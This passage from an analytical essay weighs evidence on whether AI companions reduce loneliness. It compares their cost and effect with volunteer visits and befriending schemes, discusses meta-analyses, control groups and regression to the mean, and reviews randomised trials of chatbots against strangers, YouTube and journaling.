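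Both women improved by 6 points, but the companion left Joan 5 points less lonely than she would have been without it, and Ann 4 points lonelier. These numbers are invented, and a companion might well help Ann through the first winter, but the example shows why we can learn little about women like Ann from evidence about women like Joan.

Another reason to expect the two to differ is that Freak-Poli and colleagues found that people saw *more* of their friends and relatives after a partner's death. The share who met up with them less than once a week fell by 17 percentage points among women and 19 among men in the first year, and it stayed down. Ann therefore gets her companion while people are still inviting her to lunch, whereas Joan's invitations may have stopped years ago. This means Ann has more human company to lose if the companion keeps her at home.

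### Loneliness as a signal

Bloom's worry about everyone else rests on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo's theory that loneliness is a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. For most of human history, being cut off from the group was dangerous, and people who found it painful had a reason to go back. Bloom writes that loneliness still pushes us to text a friend, turn up for brunch and try harder with the people we already have. If it didn't hurt, we might settle into isolation.

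Bloom thinks loneliness also works as feedback. A man whose friends have started avoiding him may ask what he is doing wrong, and perhaps talk less about his favourite subject. An AI companion that acts fascinated by him takes away his reason to ask. Bloom worries most about the young, and imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when other people are bored. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, since plenty of people won't use AI companions and those who do can ask for less flattery.

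Bloom himself replies that loneliness is useless as a signal to somebody who can't act on it. A person who can't leave the house and has outlived her friends gains nothing from a daily reminder that she is alone. The feedback also has no behavior to correct, since the widow is lonely because her husband died.

The evidence on duration suggests that the signal fails for more people than these. *A Moment Versus a Lifetime*, a 2025 paper on how people experience loneliness, explains that the theory predicts loneliness will usually be brief, because it prompts the behaviour that ends it. Like pain, however, it can become chronic, which researchers originally took to mean lasting at least two years. For nearly two-thirds of the lonely people in the English data, either the signal had not prompted them to find company or the company they found had not been enough. It didn't do much to prompt other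 kinds of activity either. Ma and colleagues found that, compared with people who were never lonely, those who were lonely at both surveys had about 50% higher odds of being sedentary later on and about four times the odds of probable depression, which could itself keep someone at home.

The Australian widows and widowers also fit the theory awkwardly. They saw more of their friends and family, as the signal is supposed to make people do, yet many stayed lonely. Neither more contact nor having someone to confide in protected them. Freak-Poli and colleagues suggest that friends can't make up for the loss of the person someone was most attached to. If so, the signal was prompting Ann to seek a man who had died. An AI companion may not make up for that loss either, which is a reason to doubt the third premise for the newly bereaved.

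It is also hard to tell who really can't act. Bloom names older people as a group for whom the signal is often useless, but Audrey is an older person, and her son found her a weekly call. Richard had a niece and needed a screen and some help using it. Chronic loneliness makes the judgement harder still. *Chronic and transient loneliness in western countries* (Domènech-Abella and Domènech, 2024) links it more closely than brief loneliness to unhelpful ways of thinking about other people. Someone who has been lonely for years may be wrongly convinced that the woman next door doesn't want to be bothered. Their report that nobody is available is therefore weaker evidence for the first premise than it sounds.

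When people could find company, Bloom's objection depends on what they do once they feel less lonely. Pain relief stops some patients from seeing a doctor and helps others get through their physiotherapy. Similarly, after a pleasant hour with a chatbot, a woman might not bother to ring her neighbour, or she might feel cheerful enough to finally do it. Bloom's theory predicts the first, but researchers would have to count her calls to test this.

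## The case for measuring against the best help that could be offered instead

Other people could contact the widow even if she never rings her neighbour. A charity that gives her an AI companion spends money and staff time that it could have spent on a volunteer's weekly call, a lunch club, a course of therapy or taxis to her sister's house. On this view, anyone who funds or permits AI companions should compare them with the best help that the same resources could provide.

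In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best option you give up. In the invented example, a companion lowers the widow's loneliness score from 55 to 52, while a weekly call would lower it to 48. If the charity can afford only one and chooses the companion, it gives up a 7-point reduction to get a 3-point one.

The best alternative isn't always the counterfactual. If the charity had turned the companion down, it might have spent the money on a new roof, and the widow's loneliness score would have stayed at 55. In that case, the companion did make her 3 points less lonely, but the charity still chose badly if it could have arranged the calls for the same price.

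### A worked budget

An AI companion is unlikely to cost the same as the best help that could be offered instead. Fortune (2026) reports that ElliQ, a companion device for older people, can start conversations itself. ElliQ's website lists a two-year membership at $936 plus a one-off fee of $249, or $1,185 in all. Some older people get the device free through public programmes, though someone else still has to pay for it.

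The Australian government pays community organisations A$1,970 a year for each older person they match with a volunteer visitor, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Aged Care Volunteer Visitors Scheme 2026/27 to 2030/31 grant opportunity*. Under the scheme's *National Guidelines* (2026), volunteers are expected to visit for about an hour at least once a fortnight, and at least 20 times a year. At 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, two years of visits cost about US$2,758.

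Suppose an agency has $100,000 to spend over two years, and that a fortnightly visit would help people as much as the weekly call helps the widow.

| | ElliQ | Volunteer visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person for two years | $1,185 | $2,758 |
| People the agency can help | 84 | 36 |
| Gain per person (invented) | 3 points | 7 points |
| Total gain | 252 points | 252 points |

The totals are equal, even though the visits help each person more than twice as much. Visits cost 2.3 times as much per person, so they would have to help each person more than 2.3 times as much to produce a larger total. An agency that cares most about making a big difference to each person might still prefer 7 points for 36 people to 3 points for 84.

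Other prices for visits would break the tie. *Cost-utility of a visiting service for older widowed individuals*, a Dutch trial from 2008, reports an average cost of €304 per participant per year. Even at double that price, two years of visits would cost only a little more than an ElliQ, and the agency should choose the visits. In the United States, the federal volunteering agency AmeriCorps gave one organisation $405,712 for 45 volunteer-years in its Senior Companion programme, or about $9,000 per volunteer-year. If each volunteer kept three people company, visits would cost about $3,000 per person per year, and the agency should choose the devices unless the volunteers' extra hours helped a great deal more.

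Software can be far cheaper than either option in the table. A charity that spent $100 of staff time per person setting up a free chatbot on phones people already own could reach 1,000 people. This would beat both options if the chatbot made each person just 0.3 points less lonely, but the charity would first have to find 1,000 lonely people who wanted a chatbot.

These prices leave out a lot of unpaid time. In the Dutch trial, counting the hours that volunteers and participants gave raised the cost from €304 to €553. The amount of service a fixed price buys can also change. In a 2025 briefing for grant applicants, the Australian department listed a minimum of 40 visits a year, but the later guidelines require 20. At A$1,970 a year, the minimum service costs A$49 a visit under the briefing and A$99 under the guidelines.

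Opportunity cost matters less to people who decide whether to allow AI companions but don't fund them. A regulator who bans a companion app frees no public money, and the money users save on subscriptions won't go towards recruiting volunteers. The regulator's decision depends mostly on what those users would do without the app. New York State's ageing agency, by contrast, was already running friendly visitor programmes and phone trees when it began giving people ElliQ, as Fortune (2023) reported, so it could have spent more on those programmes instead.

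### Sharkey and Sharkey on human contact

The budget assumes that the rest of a person's life stays the same when the device arrives. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, warn that it may change. They discuss robots that lift, feed, clean and monitor older people as well as robots for company. A frail woman whose carer feeds her or mops her floor also has someone to talk to, and she loses that company if a machine takes over. A son who can look in on his mother through a robot's camera may be less likely to drive over. A companion robot also gives the family an excuse: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

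They cite research linking loss of contact to stress and dementia as evidence that it does harm. In one study of 823 older people in Chicago, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over five years. Much of this evidence is correlational, and the early stages of dementia may themselves make people withdraw. But the argument holds even without medical harm if older people would miss the company.

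Sharkey and Sharkey also saw that a robot's apparent benefit depends on the comparator. They write that a robot might help someone in solitary confinement, but that a friendly social environment would help far more. Robot pets may do well in studies because the residents' ordinary days are so dull. If the comparison group had a visitor who held their hands and chatted, the pets might look less impressive.

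They don't want a ban, because robots can also bring people together. They describe an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after a robot dog arrived, and suggest that grandchildren might visit to play with one. They propose guidelines on how long carers may leave someone alone with a robot. They also suggest that a robot could track its owner's human contact and alert carers when there was too little.

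### How the baseline moves

Suppose Ruth's son visits every Sunday, and her loneliness score is 50. He buys her an AI companion, and her score falls to 47. He then worries less about her and starts visiting once a month, and her score rises to 52. If he took the companion away now and still visited only once a month, she would score 55.

A researcher who compares Ruth at this point with women who are just as isolated but have no companion will find a gain of 3 points. But she was at 50 before her son bought the companion, so it has left her 2 points lonelier. The companion caused part of the isolation that now makes it look useful. The 3-point gain is the right figure for deciding whether to take it away, but a family deciding whether to buy one, as her son was, needs the 2-point loss.

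A randomised trial that ran for long enough would detect the son's behaviour, because sons in the control group would keep visiting every Sunday. Changes in a care home are harder to detect. If researchers give AI companions to half of the residents and the manager then cuts the evening staff, both halves lose company, so comparing them will miss the harm. Researchers would have to compare homes that use AI companions with homes that don't.

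### Have institutions cut staff?

Sparrow and Sparrow expected robots to lead to staff cuts, but the closest thing to a test of this suggests the opposite. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied about 860 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes, so the researchers estimated the effects of adoption using differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. Robots made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

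This is good evidence that robots don't always replace carers, but it doesn't settle whether companions would. Many of the robots lifted people, helped them move or monitored them. Japanese law also required at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, which limited how many staff any home could cut. And a home can employ more people without anyone spending longer talking to the residents.

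Japan has since relaxed that limit for some homes. According to a summary by Toyonaka City, certain care homes that use several monitoring technologies may now have 0.9 staff, rather than one, for every three residents. A home with 90 residents who need care could therefore employ 27 people instead of 30. A draft of the rule from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare requires a trial of at least three months at normal staffing first, and homes must still send someone in person to residents who need it. Japan's Digital Agency publishes staffing ratios as a measure of productivity improvement in care.

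The rule shows that governments will let institutions replace staff with technology, the step that Sharkey and Sharkey feared. It covers monitoring devices, not companions, and permission to cut staff doesn't prove that any home has done so. But if a government made a similar rule for companion robots, a later study could treat the lower staffing as normal for a care home.

Sharkey and Sharkey describe a risk to family contact but give no example of relatives who stopped visiting because of a robot. Their one detailed family case is the man who talked more to his children. ElliQ's developers seem to have taken the risk seriously. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analysed the team's internal documents and found an emphasis on supporting users' relationships and preventing overdependence. Good design might stop Ruth from relying too heavily on the device, but it can't make her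 son visit.

### Shortages and refusals

Defenders of AI companions can reply that money doesn't produce carers or volunteers on demand. Eggleston and colleagues cite an official projection that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The care sector already has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese economy as a whole.

Low pay causes some of that shortage. Care workers in Japan earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Governments can also create shortages by cutting programmes. Voices for Service, an advocacy coalition, reports that the Senior Companion programme received $56.45 million for 2026 and that the White House requested only $122,000 for 2027. Congress has repeatedly rejected similar requests, so the programme may well survive.

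Volunteers can be scarce even when there is money to recruit them. Mountain, Hind and colleagues (2014), in *‘Putting Life in Years’ (PLINY) telephone friendship groups research study*, tried to test telephone befriending for people aged 75 and over in one British city. They planned short weekly calls for up to six weeks, then twelve weekly group calls, and paid a local charity to recruit and train 50 volunteers within a year.

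Over about five months, 42 people expressed interest in volunteering. Thirty never committed to the training, eight began it and dropped out, and four started making calls. Some of the eight had found jobs or gone back to studying, and one got tired of waiting for the older people to sign up. One of the four callers then fell ill, which left three volunteers to run all the groups. By January 2013, 55 of the 78 people assigned to befriending still had no volunteer for their group, and the trial closed early.

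Few older people came forward either. The researchers told 9,579 people about the study and received 298 enquiries, about 3%. That figure can't show how many lonely people would accept company, because many of those who got the letter weren't lonely and some may have disliked the idea of being in a trial. But an agency can't assume that everyone on its list will accept a call, or that everyone will accept a talking lamp.

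### Asking people to show up

In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, the education writer Julia Freeland Fisher argues that people make better companions than bots, but "only if we ask people to show up". She was writing about the trial that De Freitas describes, in which students texted either each other or a chatbot. Researchers brought the students together, paired them and required them to write every day, which hardly anyone does for us outside an experiment.

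So the human contact in that trial came from an organised service. Without a chatbot, a lonely student would ordinarily be left on a campus where people don't text her, so the trial can't show that simply giving up the chatbot would make her better off. It does suggest that a university choosing between a chatbot licence and a pairing scheme should seriously consider the scheme.

Fisher thinks that schools and neighbourhoods are full of potential connections but lack someone to make the introductions. A pairing scheme needs very few volunteers, because each participant is company for another. If she is right, many places lack organisers more than they lack company. Mountain and colleagues reached a partly similar conclusion, writing that a full trial would need staff dedicated to managing volunteers, more than one large city to recruit from, or both.

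However, first-year students at the same university are among the easiest people to match, because they are close in age, new to the place and often looking for friends. Joan, the woman in the earlier example who has lived alone for ten years, would be much harder to match, especially if she is hard of hearing and goes to bed at eight.

### When an offer is real

Help that nobody can deliver is a poor comparator, as is a close friend the person doesn't have. In Mountain and colleagues' trial, only 24 of the 78 people assigned to befriending received it (31%). If befriending calls reduce loneliness by 7 points but reach only 31% of the people meant to get them, the average reduction is about 2 points. An AI companion that reaches everyone and reduces loneliness by 3 points would do better.

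The charity could also give the widow an AI companion now and keep her on the list for a volunteer. But it might then count her as helped and send the next volunteer to somebody else. Under the Australian guidelines, one volunteer may visit two care home residents together, but these visits "must not replace" the home's existing activities. A charity could adopt a similar rule that AI companions must not replace volunteer visits.

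Whether help counts as available depends on who is deciding, as with the widow's day centre. The Australian government has set aside A$186 million over five years for its visiting scheme, enough for at most about 18,900 people at a time. The minister could raise that number if enough volunteers came forward, but a local coordinator with no places left can't. More money wouldn't make the lunch club or a visitor a real alternative for a man who has twice turned down the club and doesn't want a stranger in his house.

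## How much human-led help reduces loneliness, and against what

In the invented example, a volunteer's weekly call lowers the widow's loneliness score by 7 points. Most real programmes achieve less. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a review of 280 studies by Mathias Lasgaard's team in Denmark, includes 122 randomised trials. In these trials, people who received help ended up on average 0.50 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.60). That is about 5 points on the UCLA scale if scores vary as much as they did among the Shiraz students.

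Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues (2026), in *Hvilke interventioner kan mindske ensomhed?*, analyse the randomised trials in more detail. In 33 trials that measured loneliness one to six months after the help ended, the difference was still 0.41. The table gives their results by kind of help, which I converted to UCLA points using the Shiraz standard deviation of 10.8.

| Kind of help | Examples | Trials | Reduction in loneliness (standard deviations) | Rough UCLA points |
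|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness | 48 | 0.59 | 6.4 |
| Social network | Activity groups, outings | 22 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| Social and emotional skills | Role play, conversation practice | 24 | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| Social support | Visiting schemes, mentoring | 36 | 0.32 | 3.5 |

Some programmes count in more than one row. Social support, which aims to provide regular company and care, is the closest to what an AI companion offers, and it had the smallest effect of the four. A befriending scheme that lowered scores by 3 or 4 points would do about as well as most, so the widow's 7 points would be a very good result. Lasgaard and colleagues suggest that supportive relationships take time to form, and that a weekly activity over a limited period may not be enough.

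Professional training seems to matter little. Programmes led by professionals reduced loneliness by 0.66 standard deviations and those led by laypeople by 0.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Programmes that people worked through alone, for instance on a phone app, reduced it by only 0.11. Group programmes (0.59) reduced loneliness more than one-to-one help (0.31). Digital programmes (0.30) seemed to be half as effective as non-digital ones (0.60), but that difference was no longer clear once the researchers removed a few extreme results.

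It is hard to say where an AI companion belongs in this list. No human runs the sessions, as with the self-administered programmes, but a companion can ask users how they are and respond to their answers, which a meditation app doesn't do. The 0.11 figure is therefore a poor forecast for companions, though it is a reason not to assume that people will benefit from software just because they can use it at any hour.

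### Few trials recruited lonely people

Only 27% of the trials in the Danish review required participants to be lonely. Lasgaard and colleagues find this remarkable, since every programme they included had reducing loneliness as a main aim. People who aren't lonely have little room to improve, so including them should shrink the average effect. The results seem to support this. Trials that required loneliness found a reduction of 0.77, compared with 0.41 in the others, although this difference also became unclear without the extreme results.

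However, the gap may come more from how the effects are standardised than from who benefits. The same improvement in points gives a larger standardised difference among people selected for being lonely, because their scores vary less. Using the two Shiraz standard deviations (10.8 for all the students, 5.86 for the loneliest quarter), 0.41 in an open trial is 4.4 points and 0.77 in a trial of lonely people is 4.5 points. The actual trials won't have had exactly these standard deviations, but lonely participants may have gained hardly more than anyone else.

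Zeas-Sigüenza, Voldstad and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, also found larger effects in trials whose participants started lonelier. Each extra point on the UCLA scale at the start was associated with 0.04 standard deviations more benefit. They too used standardised differences, so part of that pattern may have the same cause.

Trials of isolated people are more relevant to the widow than trials of students or new mothers. One British trial recruited 435 socially isolated older people with a chronic health problem and symptoms of depression. Some received eight phone sessions over eight weeks that encouraged them to take up rewarding social activities, and the rest were pointed to public advice on wellbeing. A review that pooled this trial with 12 others found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.19, which rose to 0.23 when the reviewers excluded this trial.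 Its effect was therefore smaller than the average of the other 12, many of which had not recruited people at particular risk.

### What Masi and colleagues found in 2011

Researchers have known for years that the design of a loneliness study affects its result. Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, pooled 50 studies and kept three designs apart:

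| Design | Studies | Average reduction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One group, before and after | 12 | 0.37 |
| Two groups, not randomised | 18 | 0.46 |
| Two groups, randomised | 20 | 0.20 |

The average effect across the randomised studies, including one that only put a caged bird in people's rooms for ten days, was 0.20. That corresponds to a drop of 1.6 points on the UCLA loneliness scale, using the spread of scores in the control groups of six of the trials. Those control groups averaged 41.2 points, compared with 31.5 in a survey of healthy people over 65, so the typical programme closed about a sixth of the gap.

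In the non-randomised studies, programmes that used a phone or computer reduced loneliness by 1.04 standard deviations, five times as much as programmes that didn't. In the randomised studies, technology made no clear difference. Masi and colleagues suspect that the people who received the technology in the non-randomised studies were already more likely to improve. The same bias could make AI companions look more effective than they are, since people who download one have at least decided to do something about their loneliness.

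Their estimate of 0.60 for therapy that changes how people think about others came from only four randomised trials, but it is almost the same as the Danish figure for psychological help. Their estimate for social support was 0.16, half the newer one.

### Regression to the mean

Before-and-after studies also count the improvement that would have come anyway, because they tend to recruit people at a bad moment. Statisticians call this drift back towards the average regression to the mean, and its expected size is easy to work out:

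expected second score = population mean + r × (first score − population mean)

Here r is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Masi and colleagues put it at about 0.7 over a year or more. Suppose the population averages 42 and a study recruits people who score 56. Their expected second score is 42 + 0.7 × 14 = 51.8, a fall of 4.2 points without any help.

Dividing 4.2 by 8.05, the standard deviation in Masi's control groups, gives 0.52. That would be a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb, and it is larger than the average effect in the 2011 review's before-and-after studies. Loneliness may push people to seek company, which Masi and colleagues give as a second reason why people may improve without help.

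Regression to the mean also makes a product appear to help most the people with the highest loneliness scores. With the same mean and correlation, people who start at 66 should fall by 7.2 points without help, and people who start at 46 should fall by 1.2. We would therefore expect an app's loneliest users to improve most even if the app did nothing.

A randomised control group solves this problem, but many studies lack one. *What works to reduce loneliness* (Blodgett, Tiley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 95 studies, 49 of which had no control group. Psychological programmes reduced loneliness by 0.79 standard deviations from before to after. In the 16 studies that allowed a comparison with a control group, the reduction was 0.64, with a margin of error running from a reduction of 1.37 to an increase of 0.09.

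*Tackling social disconnection* (Hansen, Nes and colleagues, 2024), an overview of 29 reviews, warns that studies without randomised controls greatly overestimate effects. Yet in Lasgaard's review of 280 studies, loneliness fell less in the 118 single-group studies (0.38) than in the randomised trials (0.50). This doesn't rule out regression to the mean in the single-group studies, because the two designs may have tested different programmes on different people. Participants who weren't especially lonely at the start also would not regress much.

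A before-and-after figure can also understate a programme's effect. If a lockdown begins during a study, members' loneliness scores might stay at 50 while the control group's rise from 50 to 54. The before-and-after change would be zero, even though the programme prevented a 4-point rise. So we can't correct a study without a control group by subtracting a standard amount from its result.

### What the control groups received

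In randomised trials of help for loneliness, the control group usually gets very little. In *Digital bridges to social connection*, Hansen, Johansen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 randomised trials of digital help, including phone calls and online groups as well as apps. Of the 41 control groups, 22 were waitlists and 13 received usual care or no treatment. Only six did another activity, including two that kept a record of their daily activities, one that exercised or painted, one that read a self-help book and one that tried to use less water.

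One trial in the review tested something close to what AI companions offer. It enrolled 56 people with symptoms of depression and an average age of 63. Laypeople phoned one group for empathetic conversation up to 20 times in four weeks, adapting the calls to each person's preferences, while the other group continued with usual care. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% margin of error would be about half a standard deviation either way, so the trial could easily miss an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, the average for social support.

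Hansen and colleagues pooled it with a trial of an online support platform for people caring for a relative with dementia. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.27, but the two results were so different that the margin of error ran from a reduction of 1.29 to an increase of 0.75. We can't tell whether such support reduces loneliness.

In other trials, the *control* group gets phone calls. *The effectiveness of social support interventions on loneliness among older people* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 trials. Twelve compared the intervention with usual care, but three gave the control group support by phone or online. In an American trial with 89 participants, for instance, the control group received friendly calls, so a programme tested there would show a benefit only if it reduced loneliness more than the calls did.

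It is hard to tell how much the choice of control group affects the results. Lasgaard and colleagues compared results by ten characteristics of the programmes and participants, but not by type of control group. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found nine trials that compared one kind of help with another, but these were too varied to pool, so their average comes only from 16 trials with passive control groups.

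Comparing averages across trials doesn't settle the question either. In the digital review, self-guided psychological programmes reduced loneliness by 0.19, and nearly all of those trials compared them with a waitlist or no treatment. Group-based programmes reduced it by 0.34, even though half of those trials used a harder comparison, in which the control group did something else. The group-based programmes were presumably better.

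A trial with an active control can be hard to interpret on its own. *Longer single session interventions may not be better* (Kaveladze, 2025) describes a trial in which a single-session programme for loneliness did no better than a control activity about sharing feelings with people close to you. Neither may have worked, or both may have, since sharing feelings with friends seems sensible for a lonely person. A third group that received nothing could have shown which was true.

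Waitlists raise the opposite worry, since people who expect help may put off looking for it elsewhere. If waiting makes people 1 point lonelier than they would have been in ordinary life, a programme that reduces loneliness by 3 points will appear to reduce it by 4. This is plausible, but a trial whose only comparison group is a waitlist can't show whether the effect exists or how large it is. Researchers would have to put some people on a waitlist and follow others without promising them anything.

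One trial in the digital review came close to this design. Some of its 338 undergraduates were asked to cut down on social media or other digital media, some to cut down on water, and the rest to change nothing. Comparing the last two groups would show how merely being asked to cut down on something affects people's answers.

### Blinding, extreme results and short follow-ups

A lonely woman in a trial knows whether a volunteer is phoning her. She also rates her own loneliness, so if she likes the volunteer and knows what the study is for, she may report less loneliness than she feels. None of the 19 trials that Huang and colleagues reviewed blinded participants, helpers and assessors all at once. The reviewers judged only two of the 40 digital trials to have a low risk of bias. Trials of AI companions have the same problem, which will inflate their results too if users are fond of the product.

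In 58% of the trials in the Danish report, dropout was also large, uneven or unclear enough to put the result in doubt. If people who dislike a programme leave it and don't fill in the last questionnaire, the programme will look better than it was.

Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues first found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.65 standard deviations across 16 trials, but one of those trials reported an effect of 8.81. Given the spread of scores in Masi's control groups, that would be 71 points on a scale that spans only 60. Without that trial, the average fell to 0.46.

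Small trials with disappointing results may never be published. When Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate the missing trials and add them, the average effect fell to 0.14, with a margin of error that included zero. Such corrections are rough, especially when results vary this much. Huang and colleagues also found no clear sign of missing trials in their set. Still, two-thirds of the trials in the Danish report had fewer than 100 participants, so the problem could be widespread.

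Results also varied widely around these averages, and chance explains only a small part of the variation between the 122 trials. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Lasgaard and colleagues estimated, about one programme in six would leave people lonelier than the control group. Meier, Buchtova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, found an average reduction of 0.21 across seven trials of technology-based help, but estimated that the true effect in a new trial could be anything from a reduction of 1.14 to an increase of 0.63.

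Most trials are too short to show much about the effects of a product that people might use for years. Only ten of the 40 digital trials followed participants after the programme ended, none for longer than four months. Huang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.68 for social support programmes of less than three months, but only 0.17 for those of more than six months, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The longer programmes may have been weaker or served people who were harder to help. But the benefit of a friendly visitor may also fade as the novelty wears off, and the same could be true of an AI companion.

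### A fair benchmark for AI companions

For now, the most suitable benchmark for an AI companion is the average effect of social support, which reduces loneliness by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with control groups that mostly received little or nothing. A companion that did as well against a waitlist or usual care, in a randomised trial of similar length with similar participants, would be performing about as well as an ordinary befriending scheme. A before-and-after improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would not meet the benchmark, because regression to the mean could produce all of it.

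The benchmark is low. Lasgaard and colleagues have little confidence in the averages behind it, and the figure includes poorly run schemes as well as good ones. A charity that knows its visiting scheme works well should compare an AI companion with that scheme. If it could offer therapy instead, the relevant average is closer to 0.6.

Matching the benchmark would not show that a companion is as good as a volunteer. With the Shiraz spreads, a companion that lowers scores by 3 points in a trial of lonely people has an effect of 0.51. A befriending scheme that lowers them by 4 points in a trial open to everyone has an effect of 0.37, so it looks worse even though it helped people more. To find out which is better, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to one or the other.

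Evaluations could still miss some of what human help does. In a Hong Kong trial of volunteering from the digital review, which included 375 lonely people aged 50 to 70, the volunteers trained as phone counsellors and supported other older people twice a week for six months. They became less socially isolated than a group that did another activity. Measuring only the volunteers leaves out any effect on the people they phoned. An AI companion that needs nothing from its users also can't give them anyone to help.

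## Randomised trials of AI companions and their control groups

Befriending schemes reduce loneliness by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, compared with little or no help. Only a handful of randomised trials have tested AI companions, and few of them share a comparator. Researchers have compared companions with sitting alone, YouTube, a one-line diary, word games, a waitlist, another person and other chatbots. They measured loneliness anywhere from immediately after a chat to several weeks into the study, and this timing matters as much as the comparator.

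### Doing nothing, YouTube or a stranger

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested an AI companion against several comparators in one experiment. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with Jessie but were told it was human. Participants rated how lonely they felt just before and just after, on a scale from 0 to 100.

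| How they spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The same chat left people 11.7 points less lonely than doing nothing would have, 3.7 points less lonely than watching YouTube, and 0.4 points lonelier than talking to a stranger. For these real participants, as in the widow's table, the chat's measured benefit depended on what it was compared with.

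The 11.7-point gap overstates the companion's benefit. People in the "do nothing" group had to put away their devices and avoid other people and even pets, which made them lonelier, and that increase accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. The widow would have the television on during an ordinary evening, so watching YouTube is a better guess at what she would otherwise be doing.

The advantage over YouTube is uncertain. Loneliness clearly fell after the AI chat and did not clearly fall after YouTube, but that doesn't show that their effects differ. The reported figures imply a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 points around the 3.7-point gap, so there may be no advantage. The margin for the comparison with a stranger is about 6.6 points. De Freitas and colleagues describe the chatbot as "on par" with a person, but talking to a stranger could have been 7 points better or 6 points worse than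 talking to the chatbot.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers excluded the half of recruits who failed a comprehension check, mostly by misreading a question about what the survey had asked them, although the results held when these people were included. The website put people in the human group only if it could match them with a partner within a minute, and sent the rest to the disguised chatbot. Only 37% of the people who chatted with the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and the researchers analysed only those. Their loneliness fell by 9.9 points, but people who are easily fooled may differ from everyone else, so we can't attribute the extra relief to thinking the chatbot was human.

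A year later, the same team tested whether chatting still relieved loneliness when people did it repeatedly. They asked one group to chat for 15 minutes a day for a week with a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The control group only rated their loneliness once a day. In the chat group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group.

On average, a chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7. After chatting, participants were less lonely than the control group over the week as a whole, though the difference was clear on only four of the seven days. On the other three it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. More people dropped out of the chat group (23%, against 14%), probably because chatting took 20 minutes a day, while the control group needed only one or two. The results were similar when the researchers included the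 dropouts.

The scores *before* each chat are more informative because they would show any relief that lasted until the next day. The chat group's average before chatting was 36.6 across the week. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So participants seem to have been about as lonely before each chat as people who had no companion. De Freitas interprets the result similarly, calling it "acute rather than durable relief". The version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

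Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, including the one that only answered questions. Without that group, this decline would have looked like an effect of the companion.

### A one-sentence journal or a fellow student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, looked for an effect that lasted after the conversation ended. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia to one of three daily activities on Discord, a messaging app: texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing one sentence about their day. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15.

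Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% among those who used a chatbot and those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For a student who started at 45 on the 20-item scale, a 9% drop would be about 4 points and a 2% drop about 1 point.

Writing one sentence a day is a weak comparator. Students in the two texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so they spent far more time on texting than the journal group spent on writing, yet the chatbot made no more difference than the journal. However, the trial had no group that did nothing, so if writing about your day helps slightly, the chatbot did too. The groups were also too small to detect a slight benefit. With about 99 students in each, a spread of scores like that of the Shiraz students and a correlation of 0.73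 between repeated scores, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way. The trial would probably have detected a benefit as large as that of an average social support programme (3.5 points), but it could easily have missed a 1-point benefit.

Sam's designers wanted it to behave like an ideal friend, and an AI model that the researchers used to rate about 2,000 daily conversations scored Sam as more empathetic than the human partners, so it didn't fail for lack of warmth. The students were less empathetic towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that the chance to give something back may be what was missing.

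This fits the complaint by Smith and colleagues that chatbots require so little of their users, but the trial doesn't test it. Students paired with a human also had a partner who was homesick in the same week and might turn up at the same party. To isolate the effect of giving, researchers would have to vary how much support students could give while keeping the partner the same.

Some students in the peer group also gained a new acquaintance, which may explain part of the fall in loneliness. In an interview with Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said that the chat rooms stayed open for an extra week. A third of the human pairs kept using theirs, compared with 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group. About a third of the pairs also swapped contact details.

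### Word games

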